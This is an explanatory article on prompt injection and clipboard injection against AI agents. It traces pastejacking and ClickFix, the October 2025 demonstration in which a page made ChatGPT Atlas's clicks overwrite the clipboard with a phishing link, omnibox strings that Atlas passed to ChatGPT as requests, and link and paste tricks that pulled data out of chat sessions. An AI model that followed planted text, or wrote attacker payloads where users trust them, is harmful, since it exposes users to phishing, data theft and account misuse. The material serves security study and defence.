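# Prompt injection through what an AI agent writes to the clipboard and other shared interfaces

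## How can text that an AI agent writes be turned against its user?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a user's request by taking actions such as clicking, typing or running commands. It reads text that strangers wrote in web pages, emails and shared documents, and it writes to places the user trusts, such as a chat answer, a saved file or the clipboard, which holds whatever the user last copied. An attacker who controls part of what the agent reads or clicks can sometimes get their own text into one of those places. The harm usually comes later, when the user pastes a link or runs a command with no reason to think that anyone else supplied it.

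### Agents and prompt injection

An agent that operates a computer works in a loop, which *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) divides into five steps. The software captures a screenshot or the structure of the page, adds the user's request and the task history, has the model reason about the next move, sends the resulting click or keystrokes to the machine, and observes the effect, then starts again. The team, from Microsoft, mainly tested OpenAI's Operator, which is one such agent. An agentic browser, such as Perplexity's Comet or OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, is a web browser with a built-in agent that can operate pages for the user. Atlas launched in October 2025 with an experimental "agent mode". *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) gives the example of a traveller who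 has Atlas plan a trip and then asks it to book the flights.

Booking a flight requires the user's accounts, so the agent typically works in a session where the user is already logged in. Jones and colleagues assume in their threat model that the agent has the user's cookies (small files that keep a person logged in to a site) and that nobody has to log in again between tasks. The agent's clicks then carry the same authority as the user's, and the website cannot reliably tell them apart.

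Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022 in the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. The problem arises when developers combine their own instructions with someone else's content in a single prompt and rely on the model to keep the two apart. A language model has no built-in way to do that, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Database programmers solved a similar problem with hostile input by passing commands and data separately, but David C thinks it quite possible that language models will never get an equally complete fix.

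The injection is direct when the attacker types the text to the model, and indirect when the model reads the text in other content while working. David C illustrates the indirect form with a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and so influences a system the candidate can't access. The phrase "indirect prompt injection" was in use by 2023, when it appeared in the subtitle of *Not what you've signed up for*. Nearly any web page can carry such instructions to an agentic browser. Olejnik's *Security vulnerabilities in AI-powered web browsers* lists invisible page code, low-contrast text and image descriptions among the places where attackers have put instructions for Comet, and notes that the assistant could then give a normal-looking answer.

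An older term for this general situation is "confused deputy", meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority has steered into using it for them. David C recommends thinking of prompt injection this way, but cautions that engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". On that view, the sensible aim is to limit what a steered agent can do.

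### The clipboard

A payload is the attacker's text, such as a link, command or instruction, that does harm when someone uses it. A shared interface is a place where an agent can write text that a person, program or other agent later reads or uses. Examples include chat answers and the approval dialogs in which an agent asks permission to act. The clipboard is perhaps the clearest example, since it only holds text for later use.

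A computer's programs normally share one system clipboard. Microsoft's *About the Clipboard*, a guide for Windows developers, states that every application has access to it and that a program "must not use the clipboard to transfer data without the user's knowledge", but this rule does not stop dishonest developers. A new copy replaces the old one, usually without any message, and the old text may be lost permanently. Malwarebytes' *Chromium browsers can write to the system clipboard without your permission* (2022) points out that Windows 10 and 11 can restore overwritten items only if the user has already turned on the clipboard manager.

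The clipboard also doesn't reliably record where a piece of text came from or who wrote it. *Clipboard API and events* (2026), from the web standards body W3C, describes each clipboard item as one or more representations, each made up of a format name and a string of bytes, with no field for an author. text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2024) explains that Firefox and Chromium, the code base under Google Chrome, both attach the address of the source page as an extra format. But the address helps only if the receiving program looks for it, and a user who pastes usually sees only the text.

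Browsers have good reasons to let web pages write to the clipboard. In June 2010, L. David Baron of Mozilla replied on a W3C mailing list to a complaint titled *Copy to Clipboard - ambush and abuse by javascript*. He gave the example of an online spreadsheet that displays numbers with commas, where the user wants to copy a number without the commas. Such a page has to put its own text on the clipboard instead of the text on screen.

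The main safeguard is user activation, the browser's record that the user has just clicked or typed, which unlocks certain functions for the page. It has provided only modest protection. Johnson (2022), in *Web Pages Can Overwrite Your Clipboard*, reported that Chrome version 104 had accidentally dropped this requirement for clipboard writing, so a page could overwrite the clipboard as soon as someone visited it. Even where the requirement worked, he found that gestures other than the copy command satisfied it, so clicking a button unrelated to copying can be enough. The safeguard also depends on the assumption that a click expresses what a person wants, which is doubtful when an agent does the clicking.

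### Pastejacking and ClickFix

Attackers and pranksters were exploiting the clipboard well before there were AI agents. Pastejacking means altering what a web page puts on the clipboard, so that a user pastes something other than what they meant to copy. ush.it's *What you see is not what you copy*, from 2008, is an early description of the technique, perhaps the first detailed one, and says the discovery was already two years old. The basic version needed no script. The page's styling kept part of a command off the screen, and a reader who selected the visible part copied the hidden part too. The attack targeted people who follow technical how-to pages and paste commands into a terminal, the text window in which a computer runs what the user types.

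A cruder attack also appeared in August 2008, and in one respect it is closer to what agents now face. Adobe Flash banner ads replaced the contents of visitors' clipboards with a link to a site selling fake anti-virus software, and put the link back whenever a visitor copied something else. ITPro's *Adobe investigates clipboard Flash attacks* named Newsweek and Digg among the legitimate sites that reportedly carried the ads. Red Hat's vulnerability record *CVE-2008-3873* (2008) confirms that the visitor did not have to copy anything, or even click. Red Hat rated the severity as low, which is understandable if one counts only the effect on the machine, where the ad changed a line of text.

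Part of the difficulty was that ordinary businesses did similar things. The company Tynt supplied publishers with a script that changed what readers got when they copied from an article and reported the copied text back to its server. Techdirt's *Messing With Copy/Paste Could Present Security Issues* (2010) criticised the practice. It was also not obvious that the browser was at fault. Around spring 2013, the security researcher Jann Horn had a demonstration online in which a harmless-looking command contained a long invisible middle section. A Firefox user, adrian, reported it to Mozilla as a bug in *Prevent websites from tampering with data copied to the clipboard*. The reply was that the page did display the other text and the user just had not seen it.

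The name "pastejacking" comes from the developer Dylan Ayrey, whose demonstration drew press coverage in May 2016. Naked Security's *Why you can’t trust things you copy and paste from web pages* describes how a script on his page waited for the user to press the keyboard shortcut for copying, paused for 0.8 seconds, and then replaced the clipboard's contents. The replacement text ended in a line break, which makes many terminals run a pasted command immediately, before the user can read it. The attack failed in Apple's Safari browser and when the user copied by mouse, and SecurityWeek's *Pastejacking Attack Allows Hackers to Execute Malicious Code* noted that some terminal programs already warned about pasted line breaks.

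Pastejacking works only on someone who is already about to paste a command. ClickFix is a scam that avoids this limit by putting a command on the visitor's clipboard and persuading them to paste and run it. Microsoft first saw it between March and June 2024 (*Think before you ClickFix*, 2025). In that early campaign, the victim opened an email attachment and saw what looked like a Word document with an error message and a button offering to fix the problem. Clicking the button silently copied the attacker's code, and the message then changed to explain how to open Windows Terminal and paste. Later versions imitated the checks that websites use to tell people from bots. They also had victims paste into the Windows Run dialog, a small box for launching programs, instead of Terminal. Microsoft suspects that Terminal's warning about multi-line pastes had been putting victims off. The scam is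 still in use, and Microsoft (2026) described a campaign in August 2026 aimed at Mac users.

ClickFix is effective because victims run the command themselves. Security software looks for programs that behave suspiciously, but here the command comes from a user who is allowed to run it.

### Three stages

An agent can take over the first part of the victim's role, visiting the page and clicking on it. The attack then has three stages. First, the attacker plants a payload, or something that will produce one, where an agent is likely to come across it. The agent then writes the payload to a shared interface. Later, someone or something uses the payload. The attack is called clipboard injection when the shared interface is the clipboard and the user does not know that its contents have changed.

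Suppose a user copies the address of her company's sign-in page, then asks her agentic browser to order a sandwich from a nearby café and turns to other work. An attacker has tampered with the café's ordering page (stage one). While the agent fills the basket, a link to an imitation of the sign-in page replaces the address on her clipboard (stage two). The agent completes the order correctly. An hour later, she pastes the link into the address bar, sees what looks like the sign-in page, and types her password (stage three). If she also enters the one-time code from her phone, the attacker may get that too.

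Nothing in this story looks wrong as it happens. The agent did its task, and if the user checks its work, she will check the order. By the time of the theft, the café's page is closed and she is doing something unrelated, so even a careful person would have trouble connecting the theft to the page.

The attacker still needs some luck. The agent has to visit the right page, and the user has to paste the payload before she copies something else and overwrites it. She also has to paste it somewhere it can do harm, since a strange link in the middle of a report is merely puzzling. Other shared interfaces hold text for longer than the clipboard does, and the third stage does not always require a person, because a program or another agent may read the text and act on it.

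### Planted instructions and hidden-effect clicks

The second stage can happen in two quite different ways, and much of the confusion about these attacks comes from running them together.

One way is to plant an instruction in the café's page, perhaps invisible to people, that any AI system must copy a certain "order link" to the clipboard to complete the purchase. The model treats the instruction as part of its task and issues the copy action itself. This is indirect prompt injection in the usual sense. The attacker's text passes through the model, so a better-trained model might disregard it, and a record of the model's input would contain the planted instruction.

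The other way is a hidden-effect click, in which the page contains no instruction to the model. For example, an agent ordering a sandwich correctly clicks "Add to basket". The button adds the sandwich, but its script also writes a link to the clipboard. The link need not appear in anything the model reads. A user posted a demonstration of this kind against ChatGPT Atlas within days of its launch.

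Jones and colleagues attribute such clicks to a weakness in the agents they studied, which do not verify that a button's function matches its label. They examined this weakness through clickjacking, in which a visual overlay misleads the agent about what it is clicking. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) describes a more drastic version, in which an attacker who has already compromised the agent's software swaps the images of two buttons in the screenshot before the model receives it. The model selects "Acknowledge Alert", but the click lands on an administrator's button that resets credentials. That attacker starts with far more access than the owner of a café page, so the result is little evidence of how easily a website could do the same. In both cases, though, the model's choice was reasonable given its input.

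People cannot see what a button's script does either, so a person who clicked "Add to basket" would lose the contents of the clipboard in the same way. Unlike a user whose agent clicked the button, though, that person would remember having been on the page.

Calling a hidden-effect click prompt injection stretches the term, though Nolan reports the Atlas demonstration as an example of it and that usage seems to have caught on. In David C's account, prompt injection happens when a model fails to separate instructions from data within a prompt, but with a hidden-effect click the prompt may contain no attacker's text to separate. Researchers who study misleading buttons tend to use other terms. *Don't Click That* (2026), for instance, treats them as a problem of deceptive interfaces and sorts an agent's clicks into correct, irrelevant and trapped. The café button would be hard to place even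 in those categories, since clicking it does advance the task. The choice of term matters in practice because a filter that searches web pages for instructions to AI systems could work perfectly and still let the hidden-effect click through.

An attack could be a bit of both. For example, a page might persuade the agent with a sentence to click a button, then leave the rest to the button's script. The term "confused deputy" covers all of these cases, since in each one the agent uses access that the user granted to do something for the attacker.

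## Why did ChatGPT Atlas copy a link it never saw?

The best-known example of a click with a hidden effect is an October 2025 demonstration against ChatGPT Atlas. The software seems to have worked normally. The agent clicked a button during its task, and the browser treated the click as the user's and let the page write to the clipboard. The agent would not have seen the result in anything it normally observes.

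### The demonstration

Atlas launched for Mac computers on 21 October 2025. The next day, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted a video on X showing an attack on it. Android Authority's *OpenAI's Atlas browser has a security flaw* (2025) gives the fullest press account. Pliny had modified his own website so that every button put a phishing link on the visitor's clipboard. When the agent visited the site and clicked a button, the link replaced whatever the user had last copied. In Pliny's example, the user later opens a new tab, pastes the link into the address bar and lands on a fake copy of a real website.

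Pliny put the trap in every button, so any task that required clicking a button on the site would trigger it. Pliny therefore didn't need to guess which button the agent would choose or persuade it to choose a particular one.

### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence is a video that Pliny published himself. Several outlets covered it within days, including Nolan and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Atlas is already facing scams and jailbreaks*, but they describe his post and mention no attempt to repeat the test. SC Media reported a similar-sounding Atlas attack in which a "copy link" button supplies a malformed link, but it doesn't confirm Pliny's result because the user does the copying.

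The press accounts also differ on the buttons. Android Authority and Nolan describe ordinary buttons with a hidden copying action. Harper, in *OpenAI ChatGPT Browser Atlas Already Pwned In Alarming Security Jailbreak*, describes hidden "Copy to Clipboard" buttons that the AI "is being prompted to click". Pliny's explanation mentions a "copy clipboard" button, which could fit either version. The difference matters because an agent that presses a copy button has reason to expect the clipboard to change. The accounts also don't give the exact task or the number of attempts Pliny made, so the video doesn't show how often the attack would succeed.

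Still, the claim is fairly easy to believe because it relies only on normal behaviour. A click runs a page's script, and the browser lets the script write to the clipboard. The model doesn't have to obey a strange command.

OpenAI's only known response was to point Nolan, who had asked for comment, to a statement by its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey. The statement was public by 22 October, when Willison (2025) posted about it in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, so Stuckey probably did not write it with the clipboard in mind. He called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and listed the company's defences, including training the model to ignore malicious instructions.

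Two of the other defences would do little here. In "logged out mode", the agent works without the user's account credentials, but it could presumably still overwrite the clipboard, which belongs to the computer rather than to any account. "Watch Mode" helps keep the user attentive while the agent operates on sensitive sites, but a café's ordering page would probably not count as one.

It is unclear whether OpenAI ever fixed the problem. The browser's release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas* (2026), describe one update from late February or early March 2026 only as "Bug Fixes", so OpenAI could have changed how Atlas handled the clipboard without announcing it. Testing the original product is no longer practical because OpenAI has since retired Atlas.

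### What the browser allows

A web page can write to the clipboard only if the browser allows it. Under the draft clipboard specification that W3C published in June 2026, the page must have focus, which roughly means that it is the page currently in use. If the site already has permission to write without a user gesture, the browser allows the write. Otherwise, the browser checks for transient activation, meaning that the user has just interacted with the page. If the user interacted with a copy or cut control supplied by the browser or operating system, the browser allows the write. For any other button, it must request permission.

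The default answer to the permission request, and whether the user sees a prompt, depend on the browser. Chromium's default is permissive. Evan Stade, a Chromium engineer, mentioned in passing that a page could already write plain text to the clipboard on "ANY user gesture" (Stade (2024), in *Enable clipboard access via Async Clipboard API in event handlers*). A phishing link is plain text, so one click anywhere on the page should be enough to let the page copy it to the clipboard.

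Developers' accounts of Chromium's rule differ somewhat. Stade (2022) wrote that Chromium required either user activation or an explicit grant of permission. Goulikar (2024) wrote that Chromium did not yet implement transient activation for this kind of write, although Firefox did. They may have been describing different versions or different parts of the check. The disagreement hardly matters for the Atlas demonstration, because if Goulikar is right, a page needs even less than a click to write to the clipboard.

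W3C's draft specification is much stricter about reading the clipboard than about writing to it. A script may read the contents only when the user has just used a "Paste" control supplied by the browser or operating system. This protects privacy, since the clipboard may hold an address or a password. W3C treats scripts that alter copied text partly as a nuisance. It warns that they may "annoy and confuse users" and says the specification does not try to prevent this. Android Authority's definition of clipboard injection includes intercepting what the user copies, but the attack it describes requires only writing to the clipboard.

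That ranking was reasonable when an overwritten clipboard usually just irritated the reader. W3C also describes a clipboard item as, conceptually, data the user has chosen to share by giving a copy or cut command. The permission check is looser than that description even when a person is browsing, and when an agent is browsing, its user may not have clicked at all.

### Does an agent's click count as the user's?

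Browsers already distinguish some real clicks from fake ones. A page's script can create a click event on one of the page's own buttons, and the safeguard would be useless if that counted as user activation. Nguyen (2023), in *[user-activation] Fix html/user-activation/activation-trigger-pointerevent.html WPT*, a bug report for the engine under Apple's Safari, quotes the rule that prevents this. Only an event whose "isTrusted" attribute is true can trigger activation, and the attribute is false for events created by a page's script. A true value shows that the input came through the browser, but not that a human produced it.

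Chromium's tests for its own browser agent require the browser to treat the agent's click as the user's. In a test file from Chromium (2025), the test "UserInteractionTriggered" opens a blank page, confirms that the browser has not yet registered any user interaction, and has the agent click near the top-left corner. It passes only if the browser then registers the click as user interaction. Other tests in the file check that the page receives the same sequence of events that a mouse would produce, which is movement, press, release and click. Chromium's developers evidently want an agent's click to work like a person's. These tests don't try writing to the clipboard, but we can infer that a click the browser treats as the user's should normally satisfy the clipboard rule too.

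The developers have a good reason to count an agent's clicks as user activation. Many legitimate buttons, including ordinary "copy" buttons, depend on it, and the agent would otherwise keep failing at them. Accessibility software has a similar need. W3C gives the example of a screen reader, which reads pages aloud to blind users and has to trigger copying in the browser on their behalf. But a screen reader's user decides on each action, while someone who asks an agent to order a sandwich may not know which buttons it will press.

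Atlas ran on Chromium, according to Notebookcheck (2026), but OpenAI could have delivered its agent's clicks in some other way. The demonstration is better evidence, because the page wrote to the clipboard when the agent clicked. The simplest explanation is that the click counted as user activation, but Pliny's site may already have had permission to write, or that version of Chromium may not have required activation. Loading the page without clicking and checking whether the clipboard changed could have ruled out both alternatives, but the press accounts mention no such check.

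### After Atlas

OpenAI announced on 9 July 2026 that Atlas would stop working a month later, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser no longer receives updates. OpenAI gave reasons unrelated to security, and BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026) reports that James Sun of OpenAI said persuading people to change browsers had been harder than adding features to the ones they already used.

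OpenAI discontinued Atlas but kept its agent. Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) reports that OpenAI split Atlas's functions between a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser* reports that OpenAI also introduced a cloud browser on its own servers, where agents carry out tasks.

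A page like Pliny's could affect these products differently, though this is an inference from how the clipboard works, not a test result. The desktop app's browser runs on the user's computer. If the agent operates it there and the browser treats the agent's clicks as the user's, the attack could work much as before.

When the agent runs as a browser extension, the result depends on how it clicks. In *Add support for emitting isTrusted=true events from the chrome extension content script* (2023), a developer named Daniel concluded that Chrome's debugging interface seemed to be the only way for an extension to produce trusted events. Another developer, Dave Tapuska, suggested that an automation interface might also work. An extension that used an ordinary script to click might never trigger the trap, but it would also fail to use legitimate copy buttons.

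The cloud browser may be the safest of the three in this respect, because a page there could overwrite only the remote machine's clipboard, which the user never pastes from, unless the product copies that clipboard to the user's own. That exception is realistic, since W3C lists synchronising clipboards between two devices as a normal need of remote-access applications and notes that it has to happen without a user gesture.

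### What the agent observes

An agent chooses its next action from a representation of the page. This may be a screenshot or the page structure, which is the tree of elements that the browser builds from the page's code and updates as scripts change it. It may also be the accessibility tree, a simpler outline of headings, buttons and labels that browsers produce for screen readers. Some agents combine these.

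When the agent in the sandwich order clicks "Add to basket", the number beside the basket changes from 0 to 1. This change is visible in the screenshot and normally appears in the page structure and the accessibility tree too. The same click also puts a link on the clipboard, but this doesn't change the page because the clipboard belongs to the operating system. A legitimate site might display "Copied!", but an attacker has no reason to. An agent that compares the page before and after its click therefore sees only that the basket was updated.

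The agent's software may also get a report on the click itself. In Chromium's tests, this report is either a success code or an error, for example when the button does not exist, is disabled or lies outside the visible window. A success code means that the click reached the button, but does not show what the button's script then did.

A browser could fairly easily alert the agent when the clipboard changes. In W3C's model, the system clipboard has a change count, a value that changes whenever the contents do. A browser could compare this value before and after each of the agent's clicks to detect a change, though the agent would still have to read the clipboard to get the new contents. The specification also defines an event that can notify a page of a change and list the available formats, such as plain text or an image, but not the text itself. The agent misses clipboard changes because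 of a design choice about what to show the model, and its developers could revise that choice.

### Was the agent really unaware?

Pliny said the agent "has zero awareness" of the text that the page puts on the clipboard, because the button's logic is "hidden in js [JavaScript] in the backend of the site". He is probably right about the agent but wrong about the backend, which runs on the site's server and cannot write to a visitor's clipboard. A script in the visitor's browser has to do that, so the browser must first receive the script's code. An agent that read all of this code might find the command that writes to the clipboard, and perhaps the link as well.

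In practice it would often miss them. Neither a screenshot of an ordinary page nor its accessibility tree includes the page's code. The page structure may contain only the address of a script file, and the button's markup need not mention the clipboard. The script could also fetch the link from the server after the click. In that case "backend" would be partly accurate, and no inspection before the click would reveal the link.

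Even reading the code might not reveal the attack. Many legitimate websites write links to the clipboard, for instance when a visitor presses "share this page", and their code may look much like Pliny's. The agent would have to work out that this particular link should not be there.

An agent could also detect a clipboard change by pasting the contents into an empty text field after each click, or by using the browser's developer tools to see which commands a script runs. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that Atlas did anything like this. "Zero awareness" is therefore a fair description of an agent that works from the usual representations, but agents designed differently could notice the change.

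Pliny also thought that the attack worked so well because the agent had been trained to recognise prompt injections but never saw this text. That is plausible, but the accounts of his video mention no comparison that would test it. A proper test would run two versions of the page many times each, one that displays the malicious link to the agent and one that keeps it in the script. Seeing the text may not have been enough to stop the attack, because Atlas did not reliably resist hostile text that it could read. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes Atlas as the most hardened agentic browser the lab's researchers had tested, yet a comment they planted under a post on X still steered it into sending phishing messages from a user's WhatsApp account.

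### The agent as intermediary

When an agent clicks with the user's authority, neither the agent nor the user sees the whole attack. The agent sees the page but not what happens when the user pastes an hour later, and the user may see only the paste.

Srini Devadas, a computer scientist at MIT, told Nolan that if attackers can trick the assistant, "it is as if you were tricked". This is right as a description of authority, but the user is worse off than if she had been tricked herself, because she doesn't remember the page and so can't connect it with the strange link. The agent's history might list the sites it visited, but she would need a reason to look.

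Watching the agent work would help only a little. Willison wrote on his blog that a sparkle effect covered the page while ChatGPT operated it in Atlas's agent mode, and he complained that the main defence seemed to be expecting the user to watch carefully at all times. If a click also secretly copied a link to the clipboard, even a user who watched perfectly would see only the click and a sandwich added to the basket, though she would at least remember which site she had been watching.

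Browser specialists discussed the agent's position at a W3C session in November 2025 (W3C, *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model*, 2025). Web standards have long called the browser the "user agent", because it acts for the user. John Wilander said there was now "a third agent". Another participant, listed in the minutes as alanbuxey7, pointed out that an agent can click "yes" when a site asks for confirmation. So if a site displayed "Allow this page to copy text?" as part of the page, a human might never see the question.

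One proposal in the session was to treat the agent and the browser as separate parties, so that the browser could enforce rules on the agent. For the clipboard, this could mean that the browser records a click as the agent's, whereas Chromium's test now expects it to register a user's interaction. A participant named bvandersloot was sceptical of what sounded like protecting users from their own browser and wanted the group to decide on a threat model first. The objection has some force when one company makes both the agent and the browser. But as another participant, mnot, noted, a browser behaves predictably, while an agent may not. The browser can also detect a clipboard write that the agent misses, which is a practical reason to keep their roles separate.

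Banning clipboard writes after an agent's click would also block copies the user wants, such as a parcel's tracking number she asked the agent to copy. To block only the unwanted ones, the browser would need information about who clicked and whether the user asked for the copy, but user activation records neither.

### Is it prompt injection?

OpenAI's definition of prompt injection suggests that Pliny's attack doesn't qualify, because the definition requires malicious instructions in the content that the agent processes. If Pliny's page worked as Android Authority describes, it needed no such instructions, and the agent could carry on with the user's task. OpenAI also contrasts prompt injection with phishing attacks on humans, saying that the attacker instead "targets the agent". Pliny's page was set up to phish a human by having the agent copy the phishing link.

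The press mostly called this prompt injection, but the argument for doing so would also apply to every misleading button on the web. An agent relies on text that strangers wrote, including the labels on buttons. If a button reads "Add to basket" and also does something the user would never want, then untrusted text has led the model into a harmful action, which is what people worry about with prompt injection. But the same label would have fooled a person who pressed the button, and nobody would call that prompt injection.

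If Harper is right that Pliny's page prompted the agent to press a copy button, the attack was prompt injection on almost any definition, because the agent followed an instruction on the page, even though it never saw the link. In the more common account, any ordinary button would have worked, so "clipboard injection" is the more accurate name.

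## What can planted text do once it is pasted?

The damage a payload does depends on the program it is pasted into. An attacker who reaches the clipboard through an agent usually can't know where the user will paste next, so they have to choose a payload for a likely destination.

### Ordinary address bars

A web address is a fairly safe guess, because people often paste links. When the user pastes one into an address bar and presses Enter, the browser opens the page. A phishing page can then collect her password and, as Nolan reports, her one-time codes. These codes expire quickly, so the phishing page has to pass the code to the real site while the user is still waiting. The real site then accepts the password and code and lets the attacker in.

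The user can see the address before she presses Enter and again after the page loads. As Tom's Guide points out, the attack relies on her not checking it.

Pliny demonstrated this attack, and OpenAI probably stopped it in Atlas. In its release notes for 28 October 2025, six days after Pliny's video, OpenAI wrote that agent tasks now used "an isolated clipboard separate from your clipboard". That is much better evidence of a fix than the unexplained "Bug Fixes" entry of 2026. But OpenAI didn't mention Pliny or specify whether the separation covers text that a page's script writes to the clipboard as well as text that the agent copies.

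### Terminals

A terminal traditionally passes pasted text to the shell, the program that interprets commands, as if the user had typed it. A line break in the text therefore works like pressing Enter. The shell immediately runs everything before the break, unless the terminal or shell holds the text back, as many newer ones do. If the payload has several lines, the first may finish running before the user has read the last. Without a line break, the command waits on the screen, where the user can read and delete it.

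A command pasted into a terminal can do whatever the user's account can do, such as read her files or install a program, so the attacker gains more than from a phishing page. But a user whose agent has just ordered her a sandwich is unlikely to open a terminal next, unless she is a programmer. ClickFix pages get around this by persuading the visitor to paste the command. When an agent visits the page instead, the user never reads those instructions, although an agent that can run commands might follow them itself.

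### Payment fields

Planted text can redirect a payment even though a payment field doesn't run what is pasted into it. The user believes that the account number or cryptocurrency wallet address she pastes is the one she copied, so she sends the money herself. A bank may check that the payee's name matches the account and can sometimes recover a payment, but a cryptocurrency transfer normally can't be reversed.

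Criminals have for years used malware that watches the clipboard and replaces a copied wallet address with their own. A web page usually can't read the clipboard, so it can't detect whether the user has just copied an address. If it overwrites the clipboard anyway, she may find a string of random characters where she expected a paragraph. The attack makes more sense on a page where payment details belong, such as when the user has asked her agent to copy the account number from a tampered invoice. An attacker can also choose a wallet address that resembles the real one.

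### Chat boxes

A language model receives text pasted into a chat box as the user's own message. In spring 2023, Samoilenko tested how an attacker could exploit this (*New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*). A script on the attacker's page added an instruction to whatever a visitor copied. If the visitor pasted the text into ChatGPT and sent it, ChatGPT was told to include a nearly invisible image in its answer and to put text from the conversation in the image's web address. To display the image, the visitor's browser had to request that address from the attacker's server, which sent the attacker the text. Another version of the instruction called for such an image in every later answer, so a single paste could expose the rest of the conversation.

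The method was unreliable because ChatGPT's answers vary, and Samoilenko warned that the instructions might occasionally stop working. It could easily extract earlier prompts and code, but extracting passwords and access keys was very difficult. Willison (2023) called the method ingenious and later added that mitigation had started in December 2023, about eight months after his post.

Samoilenko called this "copied prompt injection". It is hard to classify as either direct or indirect injection because the attacker writes the text but the user submits it. In 2023, the attacker could steal a conversation or plant a misleading link in an answer. An assistant that can also send email or edit files could presumably do more harm after the same paste.

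### Address bars that also take requests

Browsers have long combined the address bar with a search box. If the text has the form of a web address, the browser opens it. Otherwise, it normally sends the text to a search engine, so a mangled link usually leads to a page of irrelevant results. Atlas also had a combined bar, but it treated plain text as a ChatGPT prompt by default, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas address bar a new avenue for prompt injection, researchers say*.

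Two days after Pliny's video, *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025) showed how an attacker could exploit this default. "Omnibox" is a common name for the combined bar, and Jordà is a software engineer at NeuralTrust, an AI security company. The attacker writes a string that begins like a web address, continues with an instruction in ordinary words, and contains a deliberate formatting error. When the user pastes the string and presses Enter, the error keeps Atlas from reading it as an address, so Atlas passes the whole string to ChatGPT as the user's request. In the demonstration, the instruction was to visit NeuralTrust's website, and Atlas opened it.

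That result is modest, since an ordinary link could have opened the same site. The finding is still important because ChatGPT acted on the text as a request, and an attacker can request actions that a link can't perform. Jordà's example is an instruction to delete the Excel files in the user's Google Drive.

Under "Real-world abuse examples", Jordà lists the Drive example and a trap in which a "Copy link" button supplies the string, but reports no victims and no test of either. The Hacker News (2025) calls the button trap hypothetical, which is more accurate. The files could have been deleted only if the user was signed in to Google and ChatGPT was able to act on websites for her. Tangermann, in *Serious New Hack Discovered Against OpenAI’s New AI Browser*, notes that agent mode was limited to paying subscribers. OpenAI also said that it had trained ChatGPT to ask before taking many important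 actions, so the agent might have stopped to check.

Jordà also claims that Atlas applied fewer safety checks to text from the address bar, but later in the article weakens this to "may receive fewer checks", and the demonstration doesn't compare address-bar text with other input. Even with equal checks, a model that had learned perfectly to ignore instructions in web pages could still obey the pasted string, because the string arrives as the user's request.

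### From clipboard to prompt

An attacker could combine Pliny's trap with Jordà's string. Suppose that when the agent clicks "Add to basket", the café's page puts such a string on the clipboard instead of a phishing link. The agent never reads the string. An hour later, the user pastes it into the address bar, expecting her company's sign-in page, and the browser gives it to the model as her request. If she is already signed in to the accounts the attacker wants to reach, the attacker doesn't need a fake page or her password.

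When the user pastes the instruction into the model's input, nothing marks it as text from a web page, so it in effect becomes text from the user.

She could notice the odd words at the end of the string, but SC Media warns that a user might see them only after submitting it. If she missed them, the next sign would be ChatGPT doing something when she expected a page to load.

Nobody seems to have demonstrated the full sequence. Pliny and Jordà showed the two halves in Atlas within days of each other, but if the separate clipboard of 28 October worked as described, they could have been combined only for about a week after the browser launched. After that, a user could still have copied the string by pressing a "Copy link" button herself.

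### Did OpenAI fix the address bar?

There is no public record of a fix. Jordà says he discovered and published the flaw on the same day, 24 October 2025, so OpenAI apparently had no time to prepare a fix before publication. According to Tangermann, OpenAI did not answer The Register's request for comment. Its release notes up to 10 March 2026 don't mention malformed links.

Two changes in those notes may have helped, though OpenAI presented neither as a security measure. In November 2025, it let users make Google their default search engine. For those who did, a mangled link would presumably have gone to a Google search instead of to ChatGPT. In January 2026, it added an "Auto" mode that chose between ChatGPT and Google according to the query, but this mode might well have sent a string full of instructions to ChatGPT.

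OpenAI's main security update, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), describes training the agent against instructions in the material it reads, such as emails, shared documents and web pages, but doesn't mention the address bar.

Retiring Atlas ended the problem for that browser, but the ChatGPT app's browser could have the same weakness if its address bar also accepts requests and treats a failed link as a request.

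### Valid links that carry a prompt

A valid link can also carry a prompt, so stricter link checking would not be enough. Many AI services accept a question in the web address, so a link can open the service with the question already entered. Varonis' *Reprompt* describes how Microsoft's Copilot Personal ran such a question as soon as the page loaded, as if the user had submitted it. The researchers used this to extract personal data from the user's session, and could continue doing so after the user closed the chat. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026.

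Olejnik describes a similar link for Perplexity's Comet. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a similar weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise was part of an attack that could extract emails and security codes, and Microsoft rated that vulnerability critical before fixing it.

The researchers had victims click these links, but pasting the same link into an address bar should open the same page. The browser doesn't have to be agentic, as long as the user is signed in to a vulnerable service. Such a link may be a better payload for a clipboard attack than Jordà's string, because it leads to the service's real website. A user who checked the domain of the Copilot link would find a genuine Microsoft address.

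Other services fill in the chat box and wait for the user to send the message. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes a link that filled the chat box of Anthropic's Claude with text containing invisible HTML tags. The user could not see the malicious part but had to press Enter to send it. Anthropic has fixed that injection. Oasis Security later found that a crafted link to Claude's desktop app removed the need to press Enter.

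### When copied text differs from what the user sees

The clipboard can also hold text that the user doesn't see. One clipboard entry can hold several formats, so a page can make the formatted version differ from the plain one. A word processor usually takes the formatted version, while a terminal or an address bar takes the plain one. A user who first checks the text by pasting it into a word processor might therefore see a harmless sentence, and then paste a command into the terminal. A plain-text editor is a better place to check because it uses the same version as the terminal.

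Formatting can also mislead, since a link's visible text may name one website while the link leads to another.

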